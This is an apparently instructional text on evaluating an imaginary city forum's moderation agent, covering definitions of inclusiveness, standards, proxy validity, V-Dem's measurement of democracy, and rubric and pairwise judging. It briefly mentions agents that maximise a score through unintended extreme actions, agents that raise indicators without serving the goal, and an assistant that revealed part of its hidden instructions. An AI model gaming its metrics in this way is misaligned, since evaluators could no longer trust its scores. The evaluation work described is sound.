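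Each step "follows" only loosely from the one before, because it is a translation rather than a deduction, and people who share a value can translate it differently. Van de Poel shows this by applying three conceptions of privacy to an imaginary health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app can collect more, but users need an interface for deciding who sees what. If it means that data flows only where the norms of its setting allow, such as from a patient to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers have to establish those norms and build them into the app. The same app could do very well on one conception and badly on another.

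People can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for. Delft Design for Values (2018) reports one of van de Poel's examples, the design of chicken housing, in which a rule about floor space exists to give the birds living space, which matters for animal welfare. Reading upwards is useful when an agent is already running. If the city's software counts how many posts the agent hides each week, someone should ask what the count is for. A low count may be good or bad news, so its place under inclusiveness is unclear until someone specifies it.

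The hierarchy was made for designers, and it ends in requirements for the technology, such as "Alert two residents to any first post that has gone a day without an answer." An evaluator can use this requirement to judge the agent's conduct, but also needs an indicator for what happens on the forum, namely whether newcomers then get answers.

### A definition for the forum

Suppose the city settles on a three-part definition after such a process. The indicators below are invented, as are all the forum's figures.

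| Part | Norm | Indicator, for each quarter of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every district should have a voice | $p$: the share of adults who posted, in the district where it is lowest, divided by the share for the whole city |
| Whether newcomers get answers | Residents who speak up for the first time should hear from a neighbour | $r$: the share of first posts that another resident answers within 48 hours |
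| Whether hostility drives people out | Nobody should have to leave because of how others treat them | $h$: how much more often residents stop posting for 60 days after a hostile reply than after an ordinary one, in percentage points |

Each row contains a decision about meaning. The first indicator counts all adults, not only registered residents. This choice agrees with the critics who said that the forum's regulars should not be its only judges. The indicator also groups residents by district, although the city could have grouped them by language, age or income. As Wallach and colleagues say of their own example, choosing some groups to measure means giving others a lower priority. In the second row, a reply from the agent does not count, because the norm is about being heard by one's neighbours. A resident who thinks a prompt, friendly answer from the agent is enough disagrees with the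 definition, so better counting would not satisfy her.

The third row relies on "hostile", a word that needs its own definition. Wallach and colleagues say that when an indicator reflects a concept nobody can observe directly, the evaluator has to take that concept through the whole framework as well. To define "hostile", the city could borrow the patterns of demeaning text, but it would have to add personal attacks that mention no group and exclude posts like that of the woman who reported a neighbour's slur.

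The definition also has to specify how the three parts combine. The city treats them as separate conditions for an inclusive discussion, because a fast reply to a newcomer in one district does nothing for a district where hardly anyone posts. Adding up the indicators would be a mistake here, though it works in the example of demeaning text, where each occurrence of a demeaning pattern is more of the same thing.

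One could object that this is unnecessary because a good agent can ask people what they want. In *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) built Fairy, an agent that operates a mobile phone. Fairy sorts its sub-goals into requirements, which are clear enough to carry out, and expectations, which are not. When it meets an expectation, it stops and asks the user. On the team's own benchmark of ambiguous and complex tasks, Fairy's completion rate for users' requirements was 33.7 per cent higher than the best rival's.

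Asking works well when someone is ordering a meal and can say what they want. The forum agent has nobody to ask who can answer for the whole city. It would probably ask the two employees, and their answers would become the definition without anyone else knowing. The city should write the main definition first, and the agent should still ask about cases it leaves open, such as the post that its author only half understood.

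### Four ways to say how much is enough

The three indicators describe the discussion, but judging whether the result is good enough requires a standard. The standard can be a floor, an acceptable range, a degree of satisfaction or a comparison with an alternative, and the choice can change the verdict. Suppose that in one quarter $p$ is 0.45, $r$ is 0.85 and $h$ is 4 points, and that the agent hides 3 per cent of all posts. In the same quarter a year earlier, when human moderators ran the forum, $p$ was 0.40, $r$ was 0.60 and $h$ was 6 points.

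| Form | Invented standard | Result for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | $p \ge 0.5$, $r \ge 0.7$ and $h \le 5$ | Not met: $p$ is too low |
| Acceptable range | $p \ge 0.4$, $r \ge 0.6$, $p + r \ge 1.2$, $h \le 5$, and the agent hides between 1 and 4 per cent of posts | Met |
| Degree | Average progress towards the three targets in the first row | 97 per cent |
| Comparison | No worse than the human moderators on any of the three indicators | Met |

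A floor sets a minimum for each part, or a maximum for something harmful, such as $h$. Van de Poel lists such thresholds among the ways to handle conflicting values and calls the approach satisficing, in Simon's sense. The main advantage is that success in one part cannot make up for failure in another. The forum above answers newcomers quickly, but it still fails because of the missing district. Floors are also easy to explain to residents. Their weakness is that 0.49 and 0.05 count equally as failures, and improvement beyond the minimum does not count at all.

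A standard can also rule out too much of something. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, worked out how to give an agent a goal of this form. They were looking for an alternative to agents that maximise a single score, because such agents may get a high score in a way nobody intended, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. Their agent has several evaluation metrics, and more of a metric is not necessarily better. If the vector $\tau$ holds the totals of these metrics at the end of a run, the agent has to act so that

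$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \in \mathcal{E}_0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ is the expected value of the totals and $\mathcal{E}_0$, the aspiration set, contains all the values that the user finds acceptable. The set has to be convex, which means that any mixture of two acceptable values is acceptable too.

One of their examples is an errand to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most one euro each. With $o$ oranges, $a$ apples and a total cost of $c$ euros, the aspiration set is

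$$\{(o, a, c) : o, a \ge 0; \; c \le o + a = 10\}.$$

Ten oranges are as good as ten apples or five of each, but eleven oranges are too many. The agent never converts oranges, apples and euros into a common score, because the set of acceptable outcomes already reflects the trade-offs between them.

The forum's range works in the same way. It includes the share of hidden posts, which the city wants neither very low nor very high. The condition $p + r \ge 1.2$ lets a better reply rate make up for a somewhat lower participation ratio, as long as that ratio is at least 0.4. A floor is a range with no upper limit. Ranges are more flexible than floors, but someone has to draw the boundary. A council that finds it hard to choose three minimums will find it harder to say how much of one part it would give up for another, and residents may not be able to tell from the result what it chose.

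Dima and colleagues guarantee that their agent reaches any feasible aspiration, but the guarantee does not carry over to the forum because it assumes a finite model of the environment with known probabilities, which no city has. An evaluator can still use the same form of goal without the guarantee. The condition also concerns expected values, so an agent that buys twenty oranges half the time and nothing the other half satisfies it, provided the price is right. Dima and colleagues suggest also asking for a small variance. Their method allows limits on the probability of particular events too, so the city could instead require, for example, a probability of at most 5 per cent that a district goes a whole month without a post.

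A degree of satisfaction lets the city see how far the forum has come. Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith (2012), in *Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents*, use an invented emergency to argue for such degrees. Chemicals have leaked from a plant, and a response team has to search a forest but cannot finish before dark. Searching half of it could be well worth the effort, since each person brought to safety counts. But if a goal can only be achieved or not achieved, the team might as well skip the forest.

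In their framework, each goal has a progress metric, which is a set of values that runs from no progress upwards. A function $\varphi$ gives the value reached in the current state $s$, and the completion value $a_{\min}$ marks full satisfaction. The goal is achieved if $\varphi(s) \ge a_{\min}$, and partly achieved if $\varphi(s)$ is above the bottom value but below $a_{\min}$. If the values are numbers, the share of the goal that is complete is

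$$\frac{\varphi(s)}{a_{\min}}.$$

For the lagging district, this gives 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 90 per cent. A floor would show only that the district failed, whereas the degree shows that it came close and would also show whether the next quarter is better. But the city must still choose a target because, as van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith say, nobody can define partial satisfaction without knowing what complete satisfaction is.

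The percentage can also look more exact than it is. In the emergency, the team also has to block the roads to the plant. Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith give this goal a value of 20 if all the road blocks are up and guarded, 10 if they are all up but some are unguarded, and 0 otherwise, and they call the choice arbitrary. A team that has put up all the road blocks but left one unguarded is therefore 50 per cent done, but would be 75 per cent done if the middle value were 15. A team that has blocked all the roads but one gets 0, the same as a team that has blocked none.

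Averaging can also hide a failure. When a plan has several necessary parts, van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith suggest averaging the parts' percentages by default. For the forum, the two parts that have reached their targets count as 100 per cent, so the mean is 97. If one district fell completely silent and the other parts stayed on target, the mean would still be 67 per cent, and the city could announce that its forum was two-thirds inclusive. The city would do better to report the three percentages separately.

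The framework also covered only goals that an agent achieves once. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) extended it to maintenance goals, such as a Mars rover's goal of always keeping enough charge to drive back to its base. An engineer can estimate the charge needed for the journey, but the forum has no such quantity, so its completion value will always depend partly on a choice by the council.

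A comparison tests whether the agent does at least as well as an alternative, such as a human moderator, a simpler program or no moderation at all. Nobody has to describe a fully inclusive forum to use this standard. It is also fairer to the agent in a bad year. After the school closures, for example, the forum might fall below every floor, but human moderators might have done no better. A comparison is therefore the natural standard for judging the agent's contribution, while floors and ranges are suited to judging the state of the forum.

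The drawback of comparing the agent with the alternative is that the alternative may be poor. In the invented quarter, the agent beats the human moderators on all three indicators, yet people in the least active district still post at less than half the average rate. The city also has to specify which human moderators it means, because a trained team that works in four languages is harder to beat than two employees who check the forum between other duties. Whichever it chooses, last year's figures are weak evidence because much else may have changed since then.

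Similarity to a human moderator's behaviour would be a poor standard of quality, because it would penalise the agent for answering newcomers at three in the morning, when the human moderators are asleep. Dima and colleagues suggest a measure of this kind, the distance between the agent's policy and a default policy that may come from observing people, but they propose it for safety, to keep the agent from doing anything too unusual.

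The forum's discussion should count as inclusive only if it meets a minimum on every part of the definition, because a high score on one part can't make up for a low score on another. The share of hidden posts needs both a minimum and a maximum. The percentages are useful for tracking progress from quarter to quarter, but they shouldn't decide whether the forum passes. The city can use the comparison with human moderators to decide whether to keep the agent or go back to them.

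### Why the standard should come before the results

The invented quarter is a failure, a success or 97 per cent of a success, depending on which row is used. All four standards are defensible, so someone who chooses between them after seeing the figures can reach almost any verdict without saying anything false. The company that supplied the agent would recommend the range or the comparison, and a council member who opposed the purchase would argue for floors.

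Moving the threshold has the same effect. Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith call it goal weakening when an agent lowers the completion value of a goal it cannot reach. This can be sensible for an agent that is planning its work. But an evaluator who already knows $\varphi(s)$ can guarantee success this way, because any result above zero is 100 per cent complete if $a_{\min}$ is lowered to match it. For example, lowering the required participation ratio from 0.5 to 0.45 would turn the forum's failure into a pass, even though no more people had posted.

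In the emergency, the commander cannot weaken the goal on her own. When she proposes leaving out one of the road blocks, headquarters refuses because people could walk back into the danger area, and it eventually sends a second team. The city can copy this arrangement. If the agent's supplier or the employees who run the forum want a lower threshold, they should have to ask the council, which should decide before it sees the quarter's figures.

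Fixing the standard early is also risky, because a council that has never seen any figures may ask for the impossible. Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith's agent tests for this by estimating, alongside the current value, an upper bound on what it could reach with the means it has. If the bound is below the completion value, the goal is unachievable. For example, the team needs six officers to guard the road blocks, so with five it cannot reach full satisfaction. Similarly, the forum agent can invite only registered residents to join a thread, so if hardly anyone in a district has registered, it may be unable to bring $p$ up to 0.5. The floor may still be the right standard for the forum, but missing it would then be weak evidence of how well the agent performed.

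The council can run a trial quarter, whose results do not count towards the verdict, to learn roughly what is possible. It can then publish the definition, the thresholds, the form of the standard and the period to evaluate before that period begins. If it later has good reason to revise the definition, it should also report the result under the old one.

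## Choosing proxies and checking that they measure the goal

One of the three indicators in the city's definition, how many residents stop posting for 60 days after a hostile reply, can't be measured until 60 days after the quarter ends. The city keeps this indicator for its quarterly verdict and adds two that are quicker to measure, the share of exchanges that are hostile and the share of first-time posters who post again within a month. These two, along with the answer rate for first posts and participation by district, give the city four numbers to watch. Each is a proxy, an observable quantity that the city uses in place of inclusiveness.

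### Measures of conduct, outcome and harm

A conduct measure records what the agent did, an outcome measure records what happened on the forum, and a harm measure counts damage the city wants to prevent, whoever causes it. The table lists the four indicators and one conduct measure, all invented.

| Proxy | Kind | Speed | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hidden posts that a city employee restores | Conduct | Same day | Low, if employees already review hidden posts | Bad posts that the agent left up |
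| Answer rate: share of first posts that another resident answers within 48 hours | Outcome | Two days | Very low | A rude answer counts as an answer |
| Return rate: share of first-time posters who post again within a month | Outcome | One month | Very low | People who got what they needed and had no reason to return |
| District ratio: posting rate in the least active district, divided by the city's | Outcome | One quarter | Moderate, because the city must know where posters live | Groups that are spread across districts |
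| Hostile share: share of exchanges (a post and a reply to it) that are hostile | Harm | A few days | High, because somebody or something has to read them | People who left before the count began |

Conduct measures are usually the quickest, but the city also needs outcome measures because an agent can act well while the discussion gets worse, as happened after the school closures. The city also needs to measure harm separately, because harm can be rare and still serious. Three threats in a week of 1,500 posts are only 0.2 per cent, so they would not show up in an average.

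A proxy can also measure the goal less accurately for one group of people than for another. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes models that American health systems use to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The places should go to the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict the cost of a patient's care instead. Someone who has trouble getting to a doctor costs little, however ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, because Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs.

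The city would make the same mistake if it measured harm by the number of complaints. Residents who write easily and trust the city will complain, but a newcomer who feels unwelcome may just leave, so the district with the fewest complaints could be the one whose residents fare worst.

Collecting more data does not solve this problem. Suppose that $x$ is the true value and that each reading is

$$\hat{x}_n = x + \varepsilon_n,$$

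where $\varepsilon_n$ is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches $x$. But Jacobs and Wallach point to a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, and men did so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would give a very precise wrong answer. In the same way, if the forum's software overlooks insults in one language, reading more posts will not correct the hostile share.

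A better remedy is to choose proxies that miss different things. In a guide to measuring the decline of democracy, Democratic Erosion (2025) notes that more subjective measures are more open to bias, while more objective ones may miss what is hard to measure. Records of individual events show how the decline happens in practice, but they are hard to add up for comparison. The forum could combine all three by using counts from its log, readers' judgements of a sample of exchanges, and full descriptions of serious incidents.

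### What an index loses

A council given five measures will soon ask for a single index. The obvious way to make one is to convert the hostile share into a share of civil exchanges and average it with the answer rate, the return rate and the district ratio. Hostility would have little influence on this index, because it varies within a few points while the return rate may swing by twenty. If the hostile share doubled from 4 to 8 per cent, the average would fall by only one point, and a four-point rise in the return rate would cancel the fall.

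The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has had to think harder about this than most. Its index of electoral democracy combines five components, each on a scale from 0 to 1: elected officials ($E$), clean elections ($F$), freedom of association ($A$), suffrage ($S$) and freedom of expression ($X$). Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology v16*, give the formula as

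$$\frac{1}{2}\,E F A S X + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{E}{8} + \frac{F}{4} + \frac{A}{4} + \frac{S}{8} + \frac{X}{4}\right).$$

The product is zero if any component is zero, so every component is necessary. The weighted average lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another. A country that had perfect scores on every other component but let nobody vote would score 0 on the product, 0.88 on the weighted average, and 0.44 on the index.

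Coppedge and colleagues see merit in both approaches. Voting rights matter little if the election is fraudulent. But where the law denies some people the vote, it still matters whether they can strike, protest and read independent newspapers, as they could in Switzerland before 1971 but not in Mussolini's Italy. The researchers had no strong reason to prefer either approach, so they gave both equal weight.

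The choice of formula makes little difference to the official index, which correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with purely additive, purely multiplicative and differently weighted versions, because countries that do well on one component tend to do well on the others. The choice may matter more for the forum, whose indicators can easily move in opposite directions. For example, a drive to recruit people from a quiet district would raise the district ratio, but might lower the return rate if many of them came only once.

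An index also hides which part has changed and for whom. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) criticises AI developers for this, citing an Anthropic chart that combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into a single accuracy score and an OpenAI "win rate" that reduces many people's differing preferences to one number. It recommends reporting distributions instead of single verdicts. V-Dem needs indices because it publishes more than 500 indicators for most of the world's countries, but it also publishes the components. The city has only a handful of numbers, so it can keep reporting them separately, with every district's posting rate next to the ratio.

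### Whether the numbers look right and cover the definition

The forum's true inclusiveness scores are unknown, so the evaluator has to check the indicators against indirect evidence. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds, drawing on political science, education and psychology, and Wallach and colleagues apply them to AI systems as seven "lenses" of validity. A bad result under any lens may be due to the definition of inclusiveness or to the instrument used to measure it. Because validity is a matter of degree, no single lens is conclusive.

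Before using any of the lenses, the evaluator should check that an instrument gives the same result twice when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a rating based on his students' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. For the forum, the evaluator can have the same 300 exchanges labelled twice, a few weeks apart. If 4 per cent are labelled hostile the first time and 7 per cent the second, the city can't tell whether a three-point rise between quarters is real.

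A measure has face validity if its results look plausible. To check this, the city can show the results to people who know the forum, including some who have left it, and ask whether anything seems odd. Suppose the share of hostile posts was lowest in the month the city announced the school closures, when everyone remembers bitter arguments. A likely explanation is that the agent hid the worst posts and the software counted only those still visible. The city would then have to count hidden posts too. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares this check to a statistical test that can reject a hypothesis but never confirm it, so a plausible result does little to support a measure.

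To check content validity, the evaluator looks for parts of the definition that no indicator covers, and then for things the indicators count but shouldn't. Income fails this check as a measure of social and economic status, because an artist with a fortune but hardly any earnings would rank far too low. The forum's two quick indicators fail it too. The definition concerns people driven out by hostility, but the hostile share does not record whether anybody left, and the return rate covers only newcomers. Neither would show that a resident of ten years' standing had left after a week of abuse, so the city needs to keep the slow indicator.

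Checking content validity also involves asking whether people dispute the concept. Some researchers will not call a measure valid unless the concept has a single agreed meaning, but Jacobs and Wallach ask only that the evaluator state which meaning the measure uses. Under the stricter rule, a word like "inclusive" could not be measured at all. Another question is whether the calculation has the same structure as the definition. The city's norm is that every district should have a voice, so the indicator uses the rate of the least active district. Replacing that rate with the mean of all districts would break the link to the norm, even if every count was correct.

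### Whether they agree with the right things

Convergent validity means agreement with other measures of the same concept that researchers have already validated. For the hostile share, the city could ask trained readers to label a random sample of exchanges using the written definition of "hostile". If the readers mark 11 per cent as hostile and the software marks 4 per cent, the software is probably wrong, because both used the same definition. When the instrument is a language model, the readers' labels also help check its errors, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines such model judges with these same seven lenses. A survey that asks residents whether anyone has been hostile to them is harder to interpret if it disagrees with the software, because residents may mean something else by "hostile".

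Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. This definition misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to correlate with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but this would not show that any of them measures reoffending, because they share the same flaw. Similarly, two programs that learned to recognize hostility from English posts might agree on every post in the forum and both be wrong about those in other languages.

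For discriminant validity, the evaluator checks that an indicator isn't measuring something else. Psychologists have had difficulty with tests of social intelligence, according to *A Validity Perspective*, because the results correlate highly with those of mental alertness tests. On the forum, the hostile share could be measuring disagreement. To find out, the evaluator can collect 100 exchanges that readers consider sharply critical but civil and count how many the software labels as hostile. If it labels 40 of them as hostile, a lively budget debate will count against the agent, and the agent will score best when nobody argues.

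The answer rate has a similar weakness. Neighbours can answer "When does the pool open?" in a minute, but may not know what to say to someone who describes being evicted. If the answer rate rises whenever more of the first posts are simple questions, it partly measures how easy the posts are to answer. The evaluator can calculate the rate separately for simple questions and for other posts.

Some correlation between different concepts is normal, and its absence can be suspicious. Wallach and colleagues note that demeaning text is often also hostile, so a measure of one should correlate somewhat with a measure of the other. The evaluator therefore needs to decide beforehand roughly how strong the correlation should be.

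### Whether they predict anything, and what happens when people use them

A good indicator should help predict related facts that are not part of it, which is called predictive validity. If getting an answer makes newcomers feel included, those who got one should be more likely to do other things that included people do, such as signing up for a public consultation. Suppose that 12 per cent of the answered newcomers sign up within six months, and 12 per cent of the unanswered ones do as well. An answer within 48 hours may then be a courtesy that has little to do with inclusion, or "an answer" may cover too many brush-offs. (A difference would support the indicator, but would not prove that answers cause people to sign up, since confident people may attract more replies.)

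The evaluator should repeat this check for each group. In the health-care example, Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health. The same return rate could also reflect different outcomes in different groups. In one district, newcomers who don't come back may have found their answer, while in another they may have felt unwelcome. A short message asking why they stopped would take little effort, though the least happy may be the least likely to reply.

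Hypothesis validity is similar, except that the evaluator starts from something people already know about the concept. Wallach and colleagues use the example that users often complain about demeaning text. On the forum, threads with a high hostile share should attract more complaints than calm threads of the same length. If they don't, the evaluator can repeat the comparison with the readers' labels. If the pattern then appears, the software is probably at fault. If it still doesn't, the definition of "hostile" may leave out what upsets people. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the line between predictive and hypothesis validity is blurred. This check is also weak for inclusiveness, because the indicators have few well-established facts to reproduce.

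Unlike the other kinds of validity, consequential validity depends on what happens once people start using the measure, so even an accurate measure can lack it. When American school districts used test-based scores to decide which teachers to keep, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. Wallach and colleagues warn that a system that suppresses demeaning text might also suppress text that members of a group request for writing about their own lives.

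On the forum, the district ratio has the most worrying consequences. To calculate it, the city has to know where each poster lives, and a tenant who criticises her landlord may stop posting once she has to give her address. The measure would then reduce the participation it was meant to track. Asking only for the district, and storing the answers separately from the posts, would lower the risk. If people still left, Jacobs and Wallach's rule would apply: a measure should not be used where its consequences compromise values that people want to uphold. (An agent that learns to raise its indicators without serving the goal is a further danger, which needs tests of its own.)

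These checks take time, and nobody can say exactly how many a measure must pass. Wallach and colleagues call this one of the trickiest parts of the process and suggest requiring more evidence when more depends on the result. They also want evaluators to check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new setting. For example, the share of hostile messages may fail as a measure in the month before an election, even if it worked well for threads about bus routes.

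In the invented case, the city can use the answer rate and the return rate to notice changes from week to week, but they are too ambiguous to be the basis for deciding whether to keep the agent. The hostile share could count for more in that decision if readers regularly checked a sample. The district ratio is closest to the definition, as long as collecting the data doesn't drive people away.

### How V-Dem measures democracy

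V-Dem does this work on a large scale for democracy, one of Gallie's contested concepts. Coppedge and colleagues distinguish seven principles of democracy, such as the electoral, the liberal and the egalitarian, rather than choosing a single meaning. They publish a separate index for each of five principles. They measure only some core aspects of the other two because they could not find a coherent way to measure them in full.

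Some of the data are facts, such as who has the right to vote. Most of the difficult questions go to country experts. More than 5,000 have taken part so far, and the project aims to have five answer each question for each country and year. It asks them specific questions rather than asking directly how democratic a country is. For example, one question asks how much violence between civilians accompanied an election, and offers five answers from widespread violence to none, each with a description. The experts work independently and state how confident they are.

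Even with descriptions, one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "not really". V-Dem handles this with a statistical model from educational testing. In simplified form, expert $j$ gives case $i$ the rating $k$ if

$$\tau_{j,k-1} < z_i + e_{ij} \le \tau_{j,k}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the true level of, say, peacefulness, $e_{ij}$ is the expert's error, and $\tau_j$ are the thresholds at which this expert moves from one rating to the next. The model estimates all of these together from how the experts agree and disagree, so it can correct for a strict expert and gives less weight to an unreliable one.

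V-Dem can compare experts' scales only if the experts have rated some of the same cases, but most of them know only one country. Several hundred have therefore rated at least one other country. V-Dem also asks experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, called anchoring vignettes. Since everyone reads the same description, differences in their ratings show how their scales differ.

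V-Dem publishes each estimate with an uncertainty range that, according to its model, has a 68 per cent probability of containing the true value. The range is wider where experts disagree or few have answered. V-Dem's *Methodology* page advises users to be confident that two estimates really differ when their ranges do not overlap. Its *Download the data* page warns against comparing index values from different editions of the dataset, because experts join, leave and revise their earlier ratings. The city should likewise recalculate past quarters whenever it changes its instrument.

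The project also applies some of the seven lenses to itself. Its staff look for implausible results every year, and its electoral index correlates at 0.85 and 0.90 with two older measures of democracy. Coppedge and colleagues give this agreement little weight because they doubt that the older measures are valid.

### Can all the experts be wrong together?

The main criticism of V-Dem is that its experts may have become stricter over time, an error that its model cannot detect. V-Dem's scores show a decline in democracy around the world over the past decade. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the decline in indicators that need little judgement and found hardly any. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and leaders have not evaded term limits more often. More journalists have gone to prison, but fewer have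 been killed. Little and Meng suspect that experts became stricter after years of news about democracy in danger, although they accept that leaders may also have turned to subtler methods that such indicators miss.

This is hard to rule out because, by the inequality above, raising every expert's thresholds by the same amount $c$ changes the ratings exactly as lowering the true level by $c$ would. We can use the model to compare experts with one another, but not with a standard outside the group.

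Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They concede that the model probably could not correct for all experts becoming stricter together, but they doubt that this happened. If experts had become gloomier in general, scores should have fallen everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 the electoral index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Experts can also revise their old ratings, and gloomier experts should have lowered their scores for earlier years. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts changed any score, and there was no general shift towards pessimism.

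These tests are evidence against a uniform bias, but weaker evidence against a bias that is strongest in countries often in the news. Experts could also become stricter without revisiting their old ratings.

Knutsen and colleagues argue that an objective indicator can be biased even when everyone agrees on how to score it. Anyone can check whether a country has "democratic" in its name, but the Democratic People's Republic of Korea would pass that test. Objective indicators can also get worse over time, because rulers who want to stay in power have learned to avoid the blatant abuses that such indicators record.

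*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the suspicion more directly in an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88 per cent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. About half had to answer a question about the world before rating the trend in their own country's democracy. Their average rating was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase). The difference could easily be due to chance. The question did make them significantly gloomier about the quality of local restaurants, which suggests that it affected their mood but had no detectable effect on their judgement of democracy.

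This is reassuring but not decisive. The confidence interval for the effect on democracy runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so a moderate bias remains possible, and one survey question is a weak substitute for ten years of headlines. Most of the researchers also work on V-Dem. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that experts on the United States who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than those who had not, though it could not test Little and Meng's hypothesis directly. Little and Meng later wrote, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that they had wanted to provoke a debate about measurement, not to settle how democracy has changed.

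The city's readers' standards could shift together in the same way, especially after a year of complaints about the forum's tone. The city can detect this with little effort by mixing the same 50 old exchanges into the readers' work every year. If they marked 12 of the 50 as hostile last year and mark 20 this year, their standard has changed, and the city should correct for that before it reports that the forum has become more hostile.

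## Scoring conduct with human and model judges

Suppose the forum agent hides a tenant's angry post about his landlord and writes to him privately to explain why. A program can use the log to confirm that the message went out within a minute, but no program can check whether the message was fair or left the tenant willing to try again. A judge has to read it. The judge may be a person or, because the agent writes hundreds of these messages a month, a language model that follows written instructions. Either can score a message against a list of criteria, compare it with another message, or form an overall opinion of it.

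### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria with a description of what earns each score. The criteria for the agent's private messages might be that each message identifies the sentence that broke the rule, suggests a better wording, and avoids arguing with the resident's opinion. Separate scores help the city see what to fix. But a message could meet all three criteria and still be condescending, which the scores would not show.

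*Trace2Eval* (2026) describes how one team built a rubric for coding agents. The team drew groups of criteria from the reasons people had given for preferring one piece of work to another, and experts weighted the groups at 50, 35 and 15 per cent. People then scored the work in two rounds and justified their scores with evidence. The team reworded the descriptions until people agreed closely, and settled the remaining differences before giving the rubric to a model judge. After further adjustments, the judge reached human-level agreement on several criteria. It makes sense to start with people, because nobody can tell whether a model applies a rubric correctly while people still disagree about what it means.

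Model judges can apply narrow criteria fairly well. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 cases in which a judge must decide whether a research report, or the record of a coding agent's work, meets a single criterion. Two groups of people labelled every case, and the researchers resolved the disagreements. They tested 18 models by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so a judge cannot do well by always answering yes. The best model scores were 94.7 per cent for research reports and 89.4 per cent for coding records. The human labellers averaged 94.5 and 90.5 per cent against the final labels.

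In one of the judge's mistakes, the criterion was that a coding assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. A user asked for a secret key, and the assistant refused but cited a hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed the assistant for protecting the key, even though citing the rule revealed part of the instructions.

The high scores apply only to criteria that people can check against evidence. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on subjective preference, so their test probably would not have included "Is the message respectful?"

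### Comparing pairs, and the BASALT competition

People can often say which of two waterfalls is more beautiful, even though it is hard to write a rubric for a beautiful waterfall. The MineRL BASALT competition used this kind of judgement to rank agents that played the video game Minecraft. Agents usually learn such games from a reward function, a program that scores how well they are doing. The organisers deliberately designed the tasks without one, according to their proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021). The four tasks were to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style.

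Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how the ranking worked. A human contractor watched videos of two agents that had attempted the same task in the same game world, and decided which had done better. From thousands of these matches, a rating system called TrueSkill estimated each agent's skill at each task. To combine the tasks, the organisers converted a skill estimate $x$ into

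$$\frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates for that task. The minimum of 1 in the denominator prevents tiny differences from deciding the competition when all the agents perform alike. This was a real concern, because in 2021 the judges called 80 per cent of the matches a draw, and nobody made much progress on the house.

The organisers changed the judging the following year (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). They recruited crowdworkers, tested their knowledge of Minecraft, and made them justify each verdict in writing. These reasons helped the organisers find and discard 417 poor answers, leaving 3,049 from 65 workers. Draws fell to between 28 and 44 per cent, depending on the task, though the change of workforce may explain part of this. Two human players scored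 2.43 and 2.17, the best agent 0.73, and an agent that acted at random −1.35.

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) then turned the competition into a benchmark. It published the judges' comparisons and their answers to narrower questions, such as which player seemed more human, so that researchers could test a new agent against 17 earlier players. It also suggested rough proxies for progress, such as the number of mouse clicks during building, but warned developers not to train agents to maximise them.

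*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) reused game worlds from the 2022 competition but, for fairness, replaced the human verdict with objective criteria. An agent now succeeds at the waterfall task if it places the water and has the waterfall in view at the end. This makes results easier to reproduce, but the test has become a substitute goal, like the city's survey target, because the waterfall no longer has to be beautiful or the picture scenic.

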